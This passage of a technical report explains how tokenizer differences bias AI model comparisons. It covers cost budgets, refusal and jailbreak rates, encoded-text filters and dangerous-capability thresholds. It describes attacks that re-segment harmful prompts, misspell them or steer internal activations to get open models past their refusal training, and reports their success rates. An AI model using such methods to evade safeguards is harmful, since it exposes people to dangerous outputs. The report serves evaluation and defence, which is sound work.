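| Dollars | which model gives a buyer better results for the money | prices, discounts and the mix of input and output change |
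| Computation | how efficiently a model or training method uses hardware | few developers of closed models publish the sizes needed to calculate it |

Token budgets are the easiest to enforce, and a model's own token limits apply whatever unit the evaluator prefers. Byte budgets correct directly for tokenizer differences, but equal byte budgets give a model with shorter tokens more forward passes, and therefore more computation, for the same text. The extra passes may be part of what makes that tokenizer work well. The extra computation is acceptable to a researcher testing which model solves harder problems with the same amount of reading and writing, but not to one studying efficiency.

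#### Dollar budgets

APEX-Accounting is the best worked example of budgets in dollars. Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, created it with the finance company Ramp. Benchek and colleagues chose cost as the unit because it takes in differences in both price and tokenization. They gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and converted each into tokens, assuming that 90% would be input:

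tokens = dollars × 1,000,000 ÷ (0.9 × input price + 0.1 × output price)

Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the divisor is 14 and one dollar buys about 71,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain in score from $1 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | 43.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | 12.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | 9.1 points |
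| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | 2.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | 4.7 points |

The ranking changed with the budget. At $1, Muse Spark led with 47.2% and Fable 5 scored 11.8%. At $50, Fable 5 led by less than 4 points with 55.2%, but it spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark. Fable 5 also leads the main leaderboard, which gives every model 5 million tokens, by 56.4% to 52.6%. At the assumed mix of input and output, those 5 million tokens would cost $70 with Fable 5 and $7.75 with Muse Spark. Price alone doesn't explain why Fable 5 gained so much from a larger budget, because GPT-5.6 Sol got almost as few tokens per dollar and gained far less.

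The conversion leaves out discounts for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed for an earlier request. The Decoder lists Fable 5's cached input at $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. If all the input in the 90:10 mix were cached, one dollar would buy about 169,000 tokens instead of 71,000. That difference is much larger than the effect of Claude's tokenizer change. Prices also change over time. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, so a dollar buys 25% more tokens. A dollar budget is therefore useful for a buying decision today, but it is a poor way to measure a trend over several years unless the evaluator holds prices constant.

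Telling a model its budget can also change the result. The software in APEX-Accounting showed models how many tokens they had left at every step. Three models scored slightly higher with a visible limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit, perhaps because the limit led them to settle on an answer. An evaluator should tell every model its budget or tell none of them.

#### Correcting a token budget after the test

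An evaluator who has already tested models with equal token limits can often check the tokenizer's effect without rerunning the tests. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so they could plot scores against every budget up to the limit. An evaluator with this record can compare the models at budgets that cover equal amounts of text.

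To equalize budgets, an evaluator first counts the tokens in the same test transcripts with each model's tokenizer or token-counting service. If model B needs 1.35 times as many tokens as model A, the evaluator compares A's score at 2.5 million tokens with B's at about 3.4 million. If B's runs stopped at 2.5 million, the evaluator can instead compare B's score at that point with A's at about 1.85 million. Hidden reasoning adds some uncertainty because its token ratio may differ from that of the visible text. The correction also works less well when the models knew their token limits, because a model that expects more tokens may plan its work differently.

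If the ranking is the same at both points, the tokenizer's effect on the budget did not determine the ranking. If the ranking changes, the models are close enough at that budget that the evaluator should publish both full curves instead of a ranking.

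## Comparing refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

Evaluators mainly compare models' refusal training using two measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share for which a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the refusal training, produces a harmful reply. Differences between tokenizers can distort comparisons of either rate. A model may understand a request split into unfamiliar tokens and still be less likely to refuse it, and jailbreak prompts developed against one tokenizer may be a weaker test of a model with another.

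### Refusals under altered segmentation

Safety training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests in their canonical segmentation, but it doesn't directly determine how the model responds to the same requests segmented differently. As described earlier, models mostly still understand these requests, but they may not refuse them as consistently. Alexander Wei and colleagues described this general pattern in 2023 as mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs that its safety training doesn't cover.

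Re-segmentation can test this. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) gave three open models 200 harmful requests, first in the canonical segmentation and then in segmentations selected for each model to weaken its refusals. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The table also shows the results after training that Wolf and colleagues designed to close the gap.

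| Model | Unsafe replies, canonical | Unsafe replies, altered | Unsafe replies, altered, after training | Safe requests refused, before and after training | Change in instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% | 6.5% and 6.8% | −4.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 6.2% and 16.3% | −21.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 38.5% | 9.5% | 6.5% and 5.2% | −22.7 points |

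Random segmentations also weakened refusals. When the segmentation added 21 to 40 tokens to a request, OLMo gave an unsafe reply on 22.8% of attempts. The gap between canonical and altered segmentation is far too large to be chance, but the differences between the three models under altered segmentation could be, so the results don't show that one tokenizer is safer than another.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. Wolf and colleagues read 56 replies from an earlier round that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe and found only 39 harmful. Nine didn't address the request, seven were refusals and one was garbled. A second automatic judge gave lower rates throughout, including 13.0% instead of 32.5% for one version of OLMo. Under both judges, the new training greatly reduced unsafe replies.

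Wolf and colleagues also looked for the cause inside OLMo by training a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity just before it replies. The classifier identified every harmful request in the canonical segmentation, 60% in random segmentations and 32% in the selected ones. A second classifier, which identified the topic of a request, was right 76% of the time with the canonical segmentation, 57% with random ones and 59% with the selected ones. The selected segmentations therefore weakened the signal for refusal more than the information about topic. When the researchers restored the refusal signal, OLMo refused 79% of the requests it had just answered unsafely, so it could still refuse, but the altered tokens had not triggered a refusal. Restoring the signal also made OLMo refuse 55% of harmless requests, so it is not a practical fix.

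### Training for consistent refusals

The method trains a model to behave the same way however its prompt is split into tokens. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt in the canonical segmentation, while the model in training receives the same prompt in other segmentations. Training reduces the difference between their predictions. The method needs no new examples of refusals because the frozen copy already refuses.

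Training brought OLMo's unsafe rate down to about 2% only when it combined altered segmentations with harmful prompts. The same kind of training without altered segmentations left the rate at 32.5%, and training with altered segmentations of harmless prompts alone left it at 31.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised it from 40% to 50%. Two models with the same base and tokenizer can therefore differ a good deal on this test.

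Wolf and colleagues altered the segmentation of only the prompts and kept the answers canonical. They proved that randomly varying the answers' segmentation as well raises the lowest loss a model can reach, because the model must predict how each answer will be split as well as what it says. Altering the prompts alone adds no such penalty. Models trained on varied answers also resisted altered segmentation, but the most robust of them produced 42% of its own tokens in non-canonical form, compared with less than 0.1% when the training answers were canonical.

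The researchers measured unnecessary refusals using harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. After training, OLMo refused hardly any more of these requests and Gemma refused slightly fewer, but Llama's refusal rate rose from about 6% to 16%. The mix of training prompts matters a lot. A version of OLMo trained only on harmful prompts refused 61% of these safe requests and 47% of ordinary instructions. The two smaller models also became much worse at following instructions.

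The training also does not protect against jailbreaks in general. It reduced Llama's unsafe rate from 41% to 23% against one attack that adds text to the prompt, but raised Gemma's from 47% to 74%. An evaluator who tested Gemma only on altered segmentations would conclude that the training had made it safer.

### Who can choose the tokens

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it any token sequence, but most users of a hosted model can send only text, which the provider's tokenizer splits in the canonical way. For these users, the relevant figures in the table are the canonical ones, from 0% to 3%, so a ranking of hosted models shouldn't include results that require control of the tokens.

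Some hosted services accept token numbers directly. Wolf and colleagues note that users of such a service wouldn't need access to the model's probabilities, because even random segmentations have an effect. The provider can prevent this by converting the tokens it receives back into text and running its own tokenizer on that text.

The finding probably adds less to the risk from open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can also change the model itself. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals of harmful requests almost to zero by altering its internal activity.

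People who can send only text can still change the tokens by changing the characters, as with separators in long numbers. Random spelling errors raised OLMo's unsafe rate from 0% to 19.5%, and consistency training kept it at 1% or less. But misspelling changes the text as well as its segmentation, so the tokenizer may not be the only cause. These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the size of the effect in leading hosted models is unknown.

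### Test prompts developed against one tokenizer

Giving every model the same jailbreak prompts can bias a comparison, because the prompts usually come from attempts against particular models. Suppose a phrase weakens model A's refusals partly because A's tokenizer splits it into rare tokens. If model B's tokenizer splits the phrase into common tokens, B faces an easier test and may look more resistant than it is. The problem is worse for prompts that rely on segmentation alone. If they are stored as text, B's tokenizer converts them to its own canonical segmentation and they lose their effect. Storing them as token IDs doesn't help, because the same IDs refer to different entries in B's vocabulary.

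*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides weak evidence of this effect. It describes prompts tuned to make reasoning models write far too much. Prompts tuned on a Qwen model worked better on QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 than prompts tuned on a Llama model did, and the paper suggests shared tokenizers as the reason. However, QwQ is a Qwen model, so it shares much more than a tokenizer with other Qwen models. The explanation can't apply to the full DeepSeek-R1, whose tokenizer groups digits while Qwen's splits them. It could apply to the smaller versions of R1 that DeepSeek built on Qwen models.

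A fixed set of prompts can be unfair even when the models share a tokenizer. After OLMo's consistency training, the classifier still detected the refusal signal in all 63 test prompts when Wolf and colleagues used segmentations selected against the original model. The rate fell to 92% with segmentations selected against the retrained model. Both models have the same tokenizer, so the difference comes from which model was used to select the segmentations.

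In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of what a success rate estimates. The success rate of prompts developed against the model under test estimates something different from the success rate of prompts developed against another model, and adding more prompts won't make the two comparable. Human-written prompt sets can have a similar bias. OpenAI draws its harder safety tests from real use and from attempts to break its safeguards, presumably mostly on its own models. These tests are useful for comparing versions of OpenAI's models but less suitable for ranking them against a competitor's.

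The number of attempts can matter even more than the origin of the prompts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published study had given one jailbreak method that many attempts per request and another method only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Comparing two models with such unequal numbers of attempts would be just as misleading.

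### Separating refusal from misunderstanding

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless reply that neither refuses nor helps. Some metrics count this as a success for safety and others as a failure. In this hypothetical example, two models receive the same 100 harmful prompts, and every reply based on a misunderstanding is harmless.

| Hypothetical results | Model A | Model B |
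|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80 | 85 |
| Misunderstands | 15 | 0 |
| Complies | 5 | 15 |
| Refusal rate, all prompts | 80% | 85% |
| Replies without harmful content | 95% | 85% |
| Refusal rate, understood prompts | 94% | 85% |

B has the higher refusal rate, but A leads on the other two measures. B's 5-point lead is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. A's 10-point lead in harmless replies is more than twice its standard error.

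A may still lose its lead, so the evaluator has to reword the 15 misunderstood prompts so that A understands them, then test it again. If A refuses 94% of those too, it will comply with about 6 of the 100 prompts. If it complies with all 15, the total rises to 20, which is worse than B. The 94% also covers only the other 85 prompts, and the 15 that A misunderstood may be unusually hard to refuse, so a fairer figure for B would come from the same 85.

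Published metrics differ in whether they count refusals or harmless responses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the remaining replies were harmful. Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5, under which a harmless misunderstanding could count as a success. It also reports how often the model refuses benign requests, which helps show whether the model is safe only because it is unhelpful.

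How researchers count garbled replies can greatly change a model's measured unsafe rate. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard judged 73% of garbled replies unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful. For one retrained version of Gemma, 41% of replies to one attack were garbled. Its unsafe rate was 64.0% using Llama Guard's original verdicts, but fell to 24.5% when the researchers stopped counting garbled replies as unsafe.

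A refusal doesn't prove that a model understood the request either. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that work from first-person images, tested separately whether models refused a request and whether they could identify the harm in it. The models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Some of model A's 80 refusals might therefore be reactions to an alarming word, so its refusal rate for prompts it understood may not be exactly 94%.

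Compliance is also ambiguous because, as Aziz and colleagues point out, a model that fails to recognize harm looks the same from outside as one that recognizes it but doesn't act on it. In the three models they compared, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in six languages with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they weren't refusing at random. Their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, though less strongly. Like the comparisons across languages described earlier, the study doesn't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of scarcer training data.

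#### Judges that make different errors on different models

Even clear categories don't help if the judge sorts one model's replies less accurately than another's. For a judge that labels replies harmful or harmless:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both comply with half of all harmful requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge detects 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The researchers also cite evidence that real judges have such biases. In one study, two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models.

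Searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" is no more reliable. When Wolf and colleagues did this, they missed between 7% and 31% of refusals, depending on the model.

### Filters based on characters per token

Some safeguards examine a prompt before the model receives it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that detects encoded text from the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but split encoded text into short ones. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token, and an encoded version of the same length into 294 tokens, an average of 2.1.

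The filter blocks any prompt whose average is below a cut-off. The best cut-offs were 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. With these cut-offs, the filter separated ordinary from encoded prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy on a set of about 120,000 English prompts.

Each tokenizer needs its own cut-off because the same text averages a different number of characters per token under each. A prompt that averages 2.8 with Qwen 3's tokenizer passes Qwen's cut-off but would fail GPT-4o's. Ordinary English usually averages well above all four cut-offs, so using a similar tokenizer's cut-off may cause few errors, but a larger change in tokenizer could cause many. If a new tokenizer produces 1.42 times as many tokens, as Claude's did on one English document, an ordinary prompt's average would fall from 4.0 to 2.8 characters per token, and a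 filter with the old cut-off of 2.9 would block it.

Changing the filter's cutoff is not enough for other languages. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the filter was much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, which also has few characters per token. They suggest first using GPT-2's tokenizer to identify such scripts. For prompts that mix ordinary and encoded text, they calculate the average number of characters per token over a short moving window.

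An evaluator comparing hosted models should count blocked prompts separately from refusals. Otherwise, a poorly configured filter can make a model seem more cautious than it is, on both harmless and harmful requests.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Decide who the test is meant to represent: someone who can send only text, someone who can send token numbers, or someone with the weights. Give every model the same kind of access and the same number of attempts per request. Record whether the provider's filters are on.

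2. Check that the prompts really ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political" prompts from a published test and found that complying with them would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Add a matching set of harmless requests, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

3. Use a common set of plainly worded prompts that nobody developed against any of the models. To test resistance to jailbreaks, have the same team develop prompts against each model separately, with equal time and computing resources. Then try each set on the other models as well, and report those results separately. If each model does worse on its own set, a ranking based on only one set would have been unfair.

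4. Give each model its prompts in its own chat format, and inspect the exact input. Wolf and colleagues first reported an unsafe rate of 56.5% for OLMo with altered segmentation. After they corrected two formatting errors in the test software, it was 40.0%.

5. Sort every reply into one of four groups: refused, complied, misunderstood or garbled. *INSEP* (2026) offers a useful model for this. One judge answers three separate questions, about whether the reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request, and a different classifier scores harm. To check comprehension, ask each model harmless questions in the same format and language, and retest misunderstood prompts in clearer wording.

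6. Have people label a random sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the judge's errors for each model. If they differ, correct the measured rates:

   true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this correction gives 50% for both models. It is unreliable if the sample is small or the judge is barely better than chance.

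7. Publish the count in each group, the refusal rate for harmless requests and the number of blocked prompts, all with confidence intervals. Add the refusal rate for the prompts that every model understood. If the ranking changes with the treatment of misunderstood or garbled replies, report both rankings and the prompts responsible for the change.

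## Checking results against dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in a hazardous field, such as weapons development or hacking, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A tokenizer effect of a few points matters here only if a result is close to the threshold, or if the developer's argument that the model is safe depends on comparing it with an earlier one.

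### How developers state their thresholds

The leading developers mostly describe their thresholds as things people could do with a model, not as benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026, still listed as current that December), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one applies to models that could replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whose skills a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

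OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels, and in April the company added a further set, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

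Anthropic's rules on thresholds and risk reports don't mention tokenizers. Neither do the provisions on testing and reference models in the EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. So evaluators have to look for a tokenizer change themselves. Before comparing scores from two system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), a reader should check both cards for the tokenizer and the token limits.

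Some threshold decisions depend very little on exact scores. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected of future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Correcting current test scores for tokenizer differences would have had little effect on that decision.

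### Absolute thresholds and relative judgements

An absolute threshold concerns what a user can do with a model, regardless of what other models can do. A relative judgement compares how capable or dangerous models are. System cards often contain both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 makes the absolute judgement that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the experts needed for a new one. It also makes a relative judgement, that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on cyber tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main comparison model.

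For an absolute threshold, the evaluator should look for the input format and token budget that bring out the most ability, and should not adjust the resulting score for the tokenizer. Raising the score to compensate for an awkward tokenizer would credit the model with ability that no user can get from it, and lowering it because the tokenizer suits the task would hide a real danger. The formats worth trying depend on what the user can control, since most users of hosted models can change the text but not how it is split into tokens.

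*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability, for instance with better tools, more computation or fine-tuning. Developers' elicitation has sometimes fallen short. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

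Trying many formats and reporting the best score can also overstate ability. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good formats, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

Judging whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor requires accounting for differences between their tokenizers. A fixed token limit, or a question format that suited the older tokenizer, can lower the new model's score without making the model any safer. Evaluators should set token limits that allow both models the same amount of text, try the same formats on both, and compare their best results as well as their results on the plain format. If the new tokenizer makes the model better at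 a hazardous task under all these conditions, the model is more dangerous than its predecessor, and the comparison should include that advantage.

Anthropic compares new models with earlier ones to decide when it must publish a new risk analysis. One trigger is the release of a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic also described an earlier commitment in February 2026, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's tokenizer changed with Opus 4.7, so comparing a later model with Opus 4.5 at equal token limits could make the newer model look less capable than it is and a report seem unnecessary.

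### "Similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code of Practice

According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. It lets them skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, including independent external testing of the risk in question. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

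- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On quick but up-to-date benchmarks for the risk, the new model never scores above the reference model, apart from "a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

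The Code's "negligible margin of error" lets a model qualify with slightly higher scores than the reference, but companies must also allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes it harder to qualify. The Code doesn't quantify either margin. The safety margin seems to cover error from a tokenizer change, and the tokenizer is arguably an architectural detail that the company should consider under the last condition.

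Requiring a new model to score no higher than the reference on every benchmark protects well against luck but poorly against an error that affects all the benchmarks. Suppose the new model is truly better on five benchmarks, by one standard error of the difference on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it scores no higher on any of them is about 1 in 10,000. That chance rises to 3% if a tokenizer change lowers the model's score on every benchmark by one standard error, and to 42% if it lowers each score by two.

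The company can't easily claim to be unfamiliar with either tokenizer. A model can serve as a reference only if the company has enough insight into its characteristics, and the Code assumes that it has this insight into its own models.

### Is controlling for the tokenizer worth the cost?

Evaluators have limited time, and other choices usually affect results more than the tokenizer does. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of a risk. As described earlier, a different scaffold can change scores considerably, and a much larger token budget raises time horizons far more than a tokenizer change like Claude's is likely to lower them. The choice of tasks also matters, since a cyber test without long strings of digits or code may barely depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Spending a week on segmentation without ever giving the model proper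 tools would probably make the assessment worse.

The argument for controlling for tokenizer differences is that their effects are systematic, so repeated runs don't remove them and the same model family can be at a disadvantage every time. The effects also tend to appear at a version change, when developers compare the new model with the old one. They are harder to notice than the effects of a poor scaffold. A model that runs out of tokens slightly earlier than its predecessor looks slightly weaker, whereas a poor scaffold leaves visible errors such as failed tool calls.

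Some checks are also much more expensive than others. Counting tokens is quick, but rerunning 60 agent tasks with a limit of 5 million tokens each could cost up to $4,200 per run at the Claude Fable 5 prices given earlier, if 90% of the tokens are input. It makes sense to count tokens in every evaluation, rerun tasks when the tokenizer changes, and do the other checks only when the result is close to a threshold or a relative claim depends on it.

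### A protocol

1. **Record the tokenizer and its tokens per byte.** Note the model version, the tokenizer if it is public, and the number of tokens per byte for the test's prompts, tool results and answers. For agent tests, also record how many tokens each run had used when it reached its final score.

2. **Rerun a fixed set of anchor tasks when the tokenizer changes.** Anchor tasks stay the same across model generations. Run the old and new models on them with the same current software, because an old score may also reflect an old scaffold. Include tasks in ordinary English as well as ones with long numbers, code or dates. If the new model falls behind only on the latter, the tokenizer is a plausible cause. Small sets detect only large shifts: with 60 tasks, of which the two models disagree on 12, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points.

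3. **Vary the format of sensitive items.** Use the procedures described earlier for arithmetic, spelling and dates. Where possible, test a version of the model without refusal training, so that a gain doesn't just reflect fewer refusals.

4. **Sweep the budget.** Plot each model's score against the number of tokens it used, and compare the models where their budgets cover equal amounts of text. For an absolute threshold, continue until extra tokens stop helping or until the cost exceeds what a realistic attacker would pay.

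5. **Report the range.** Give the lowest and highest scores and the conditions that produced them, with a confidence interval for each. An average over formats describes no real user.

6. **Add a margin if the decision would change within the range.** For an absolute threshold, start from the highest score that a realistic user could obtain, add an allowance for chance, and treat the threshold as crossed if the total reaches it. For a relative claim, reject "no more capable" if the new model leads by more than a negligible amount under any fair condition, or if the interval for the difference is too wide to support the claim.

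The Code supports the last step, since its general rule for accepting risks requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and other uncertainties. Choosing the size of the margin is harder. Anthropic had promised a buffer between its tests and the next dangerous level of ability, but admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions for it. A margin for the tokenizer is easier to justify because the evaluator can measure how much the score changes.

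### A borderline case

Suppose a developer wants to treat a new model as similarly safe to its predecessor on cyber risk. It tests versions of both models without refusal training on the same 200 hacking tasks. The developer considers solving 60% of the tasks a sign of dangerous ability and will add stronger safeguards to any model that reaches that threshold. The new model's tokenizer uses 1.3 times as many tokens as the old one for the same transcripts. Forty of the tasks involve long hexadecimal strings, so the evaluator also tests a format with spaces between the bytes, which it chose beforehand using separate tasks.

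| Hypothetical conditions | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain format, 2.5 million tokens each | 54.0% | 52.0% | −2.0 |
| Spaced format, 2.5 million tokens each | 54.5% | 56.0% | +1.5 |
| Spaced format, equal text (2.5 and 3.25 million tokens) | 54.5% | 57.5% | +3.0 |
| Spaced format, larger equal-text budgets (10 and 13 million tokens) | 58.5% | 63.0% | +4.5 |

Both results from the original test, in the first row, favour the developer. The new model scores below its predecessor, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for its score is 57.8%, which is still under 60%. Allowing for chance in the usual way would therefore not have revealed the problem.

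With spaces and equal text, the upper end rises to about 63%, so the developer can no longer rule out that the model reaches the threshold. With the larger budget, the score itself passes 60%. Any user can type spaces, and 13 million tokens would cost about $180 at the prices used above, which a serious attacker could afford. The developer should therefore add the safeguards, whether the spaces helped because of the tokenizer or because they made the strings easier to follow.

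The relative claim fails too. If the two models disagree on 40 of the 200 tasks, the final difference of 4.5 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 11. The developer needs evidence that the new model isn't more capable, but this result leaves that open, and the new model leads in every row except the first. It should therefore go through the full assessment, including external testing.

The developer also needs to reassess the reference model. It scored 58.5% with the larger budget, and the uncertainty range extends up to about 64%, so the developer can't rule out that this model also reaches the threshold. Under the Code, a model can't serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If this model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the duties it had skipped.

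The tokenizer was not the main problem for the absolute threshold. The larger budget contributed 5.5 of the 11 points that the new model's score gained. If the gains simply add up, 13 million tokens would have raised the plain-format score to about 59%, close enough to 60% for the developer to reach the same decision without testing another format. The tokenizer checks mattered more for the relative claim, because changing the format and equalizing the text moved the gap by 5 points, while the larger budget moved it by only 1.5.

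### When the tokenizer is secret

An outside evaluator can carry out most of this protocol without seeing the tokenizer. Changing the format only requires sending text, and the evaluator can count the bytes of everything visible in a transcript. It is harder to notice that a tokenizer has changed or to measure reasoning that the provider hides.

To detect a change, the evaluator can keep a file of fixed texts (English, code, long numbers, chemical names and several other languages) and count their tokens for every new model. To exclude any fixed text that the provider adds around each message, the evaluator can send one copy of a text and then ten copies on separate lines:

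tokens per copy ≈ (count for ten copies − count for one copy) ÷ 9

If a text's token count changes between versions, the tokenizer has probably changed. If the count stays the same for every text, the tokenizer is probably the same, though counts alone can't prove it. A provider without a counting service may still report token use for billing, and those counts can be used instead.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, the evaluator has to estimate the equal-text budget. If the new tokenizer uses 1.0 to 1.4 times as many tokens on visible text, depending on the kind of text, the evaluator can calculate the budget at both ends of that range. If the models rank the same at both ends, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the exact ratio for the hidden reasoning.

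Without revealing its vocabulary, the developer could also confirm whether the tokenizer changed, explain how it groups digits, count the tokens in the evaluator's transcripts, or run the re-segmentation tests itself. Samwald and colleagues give evaluators some support for requesting such help. Under the Code, evaluation teams should receive adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its raw outputs, written reasoning and other technical details. External evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it.

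Evaluators should save their transcripts and token records before the provider withdraws the older model, because they can't rerun the anchor tasks afterward. With those records, they can estimate how many tokens the new tokenizer would need for the old model's work. If the provider won't share even token counts, evaluators should report results for equal amounts of visible text and use a wider margin for any claim that the new model is no more capable than the old one.
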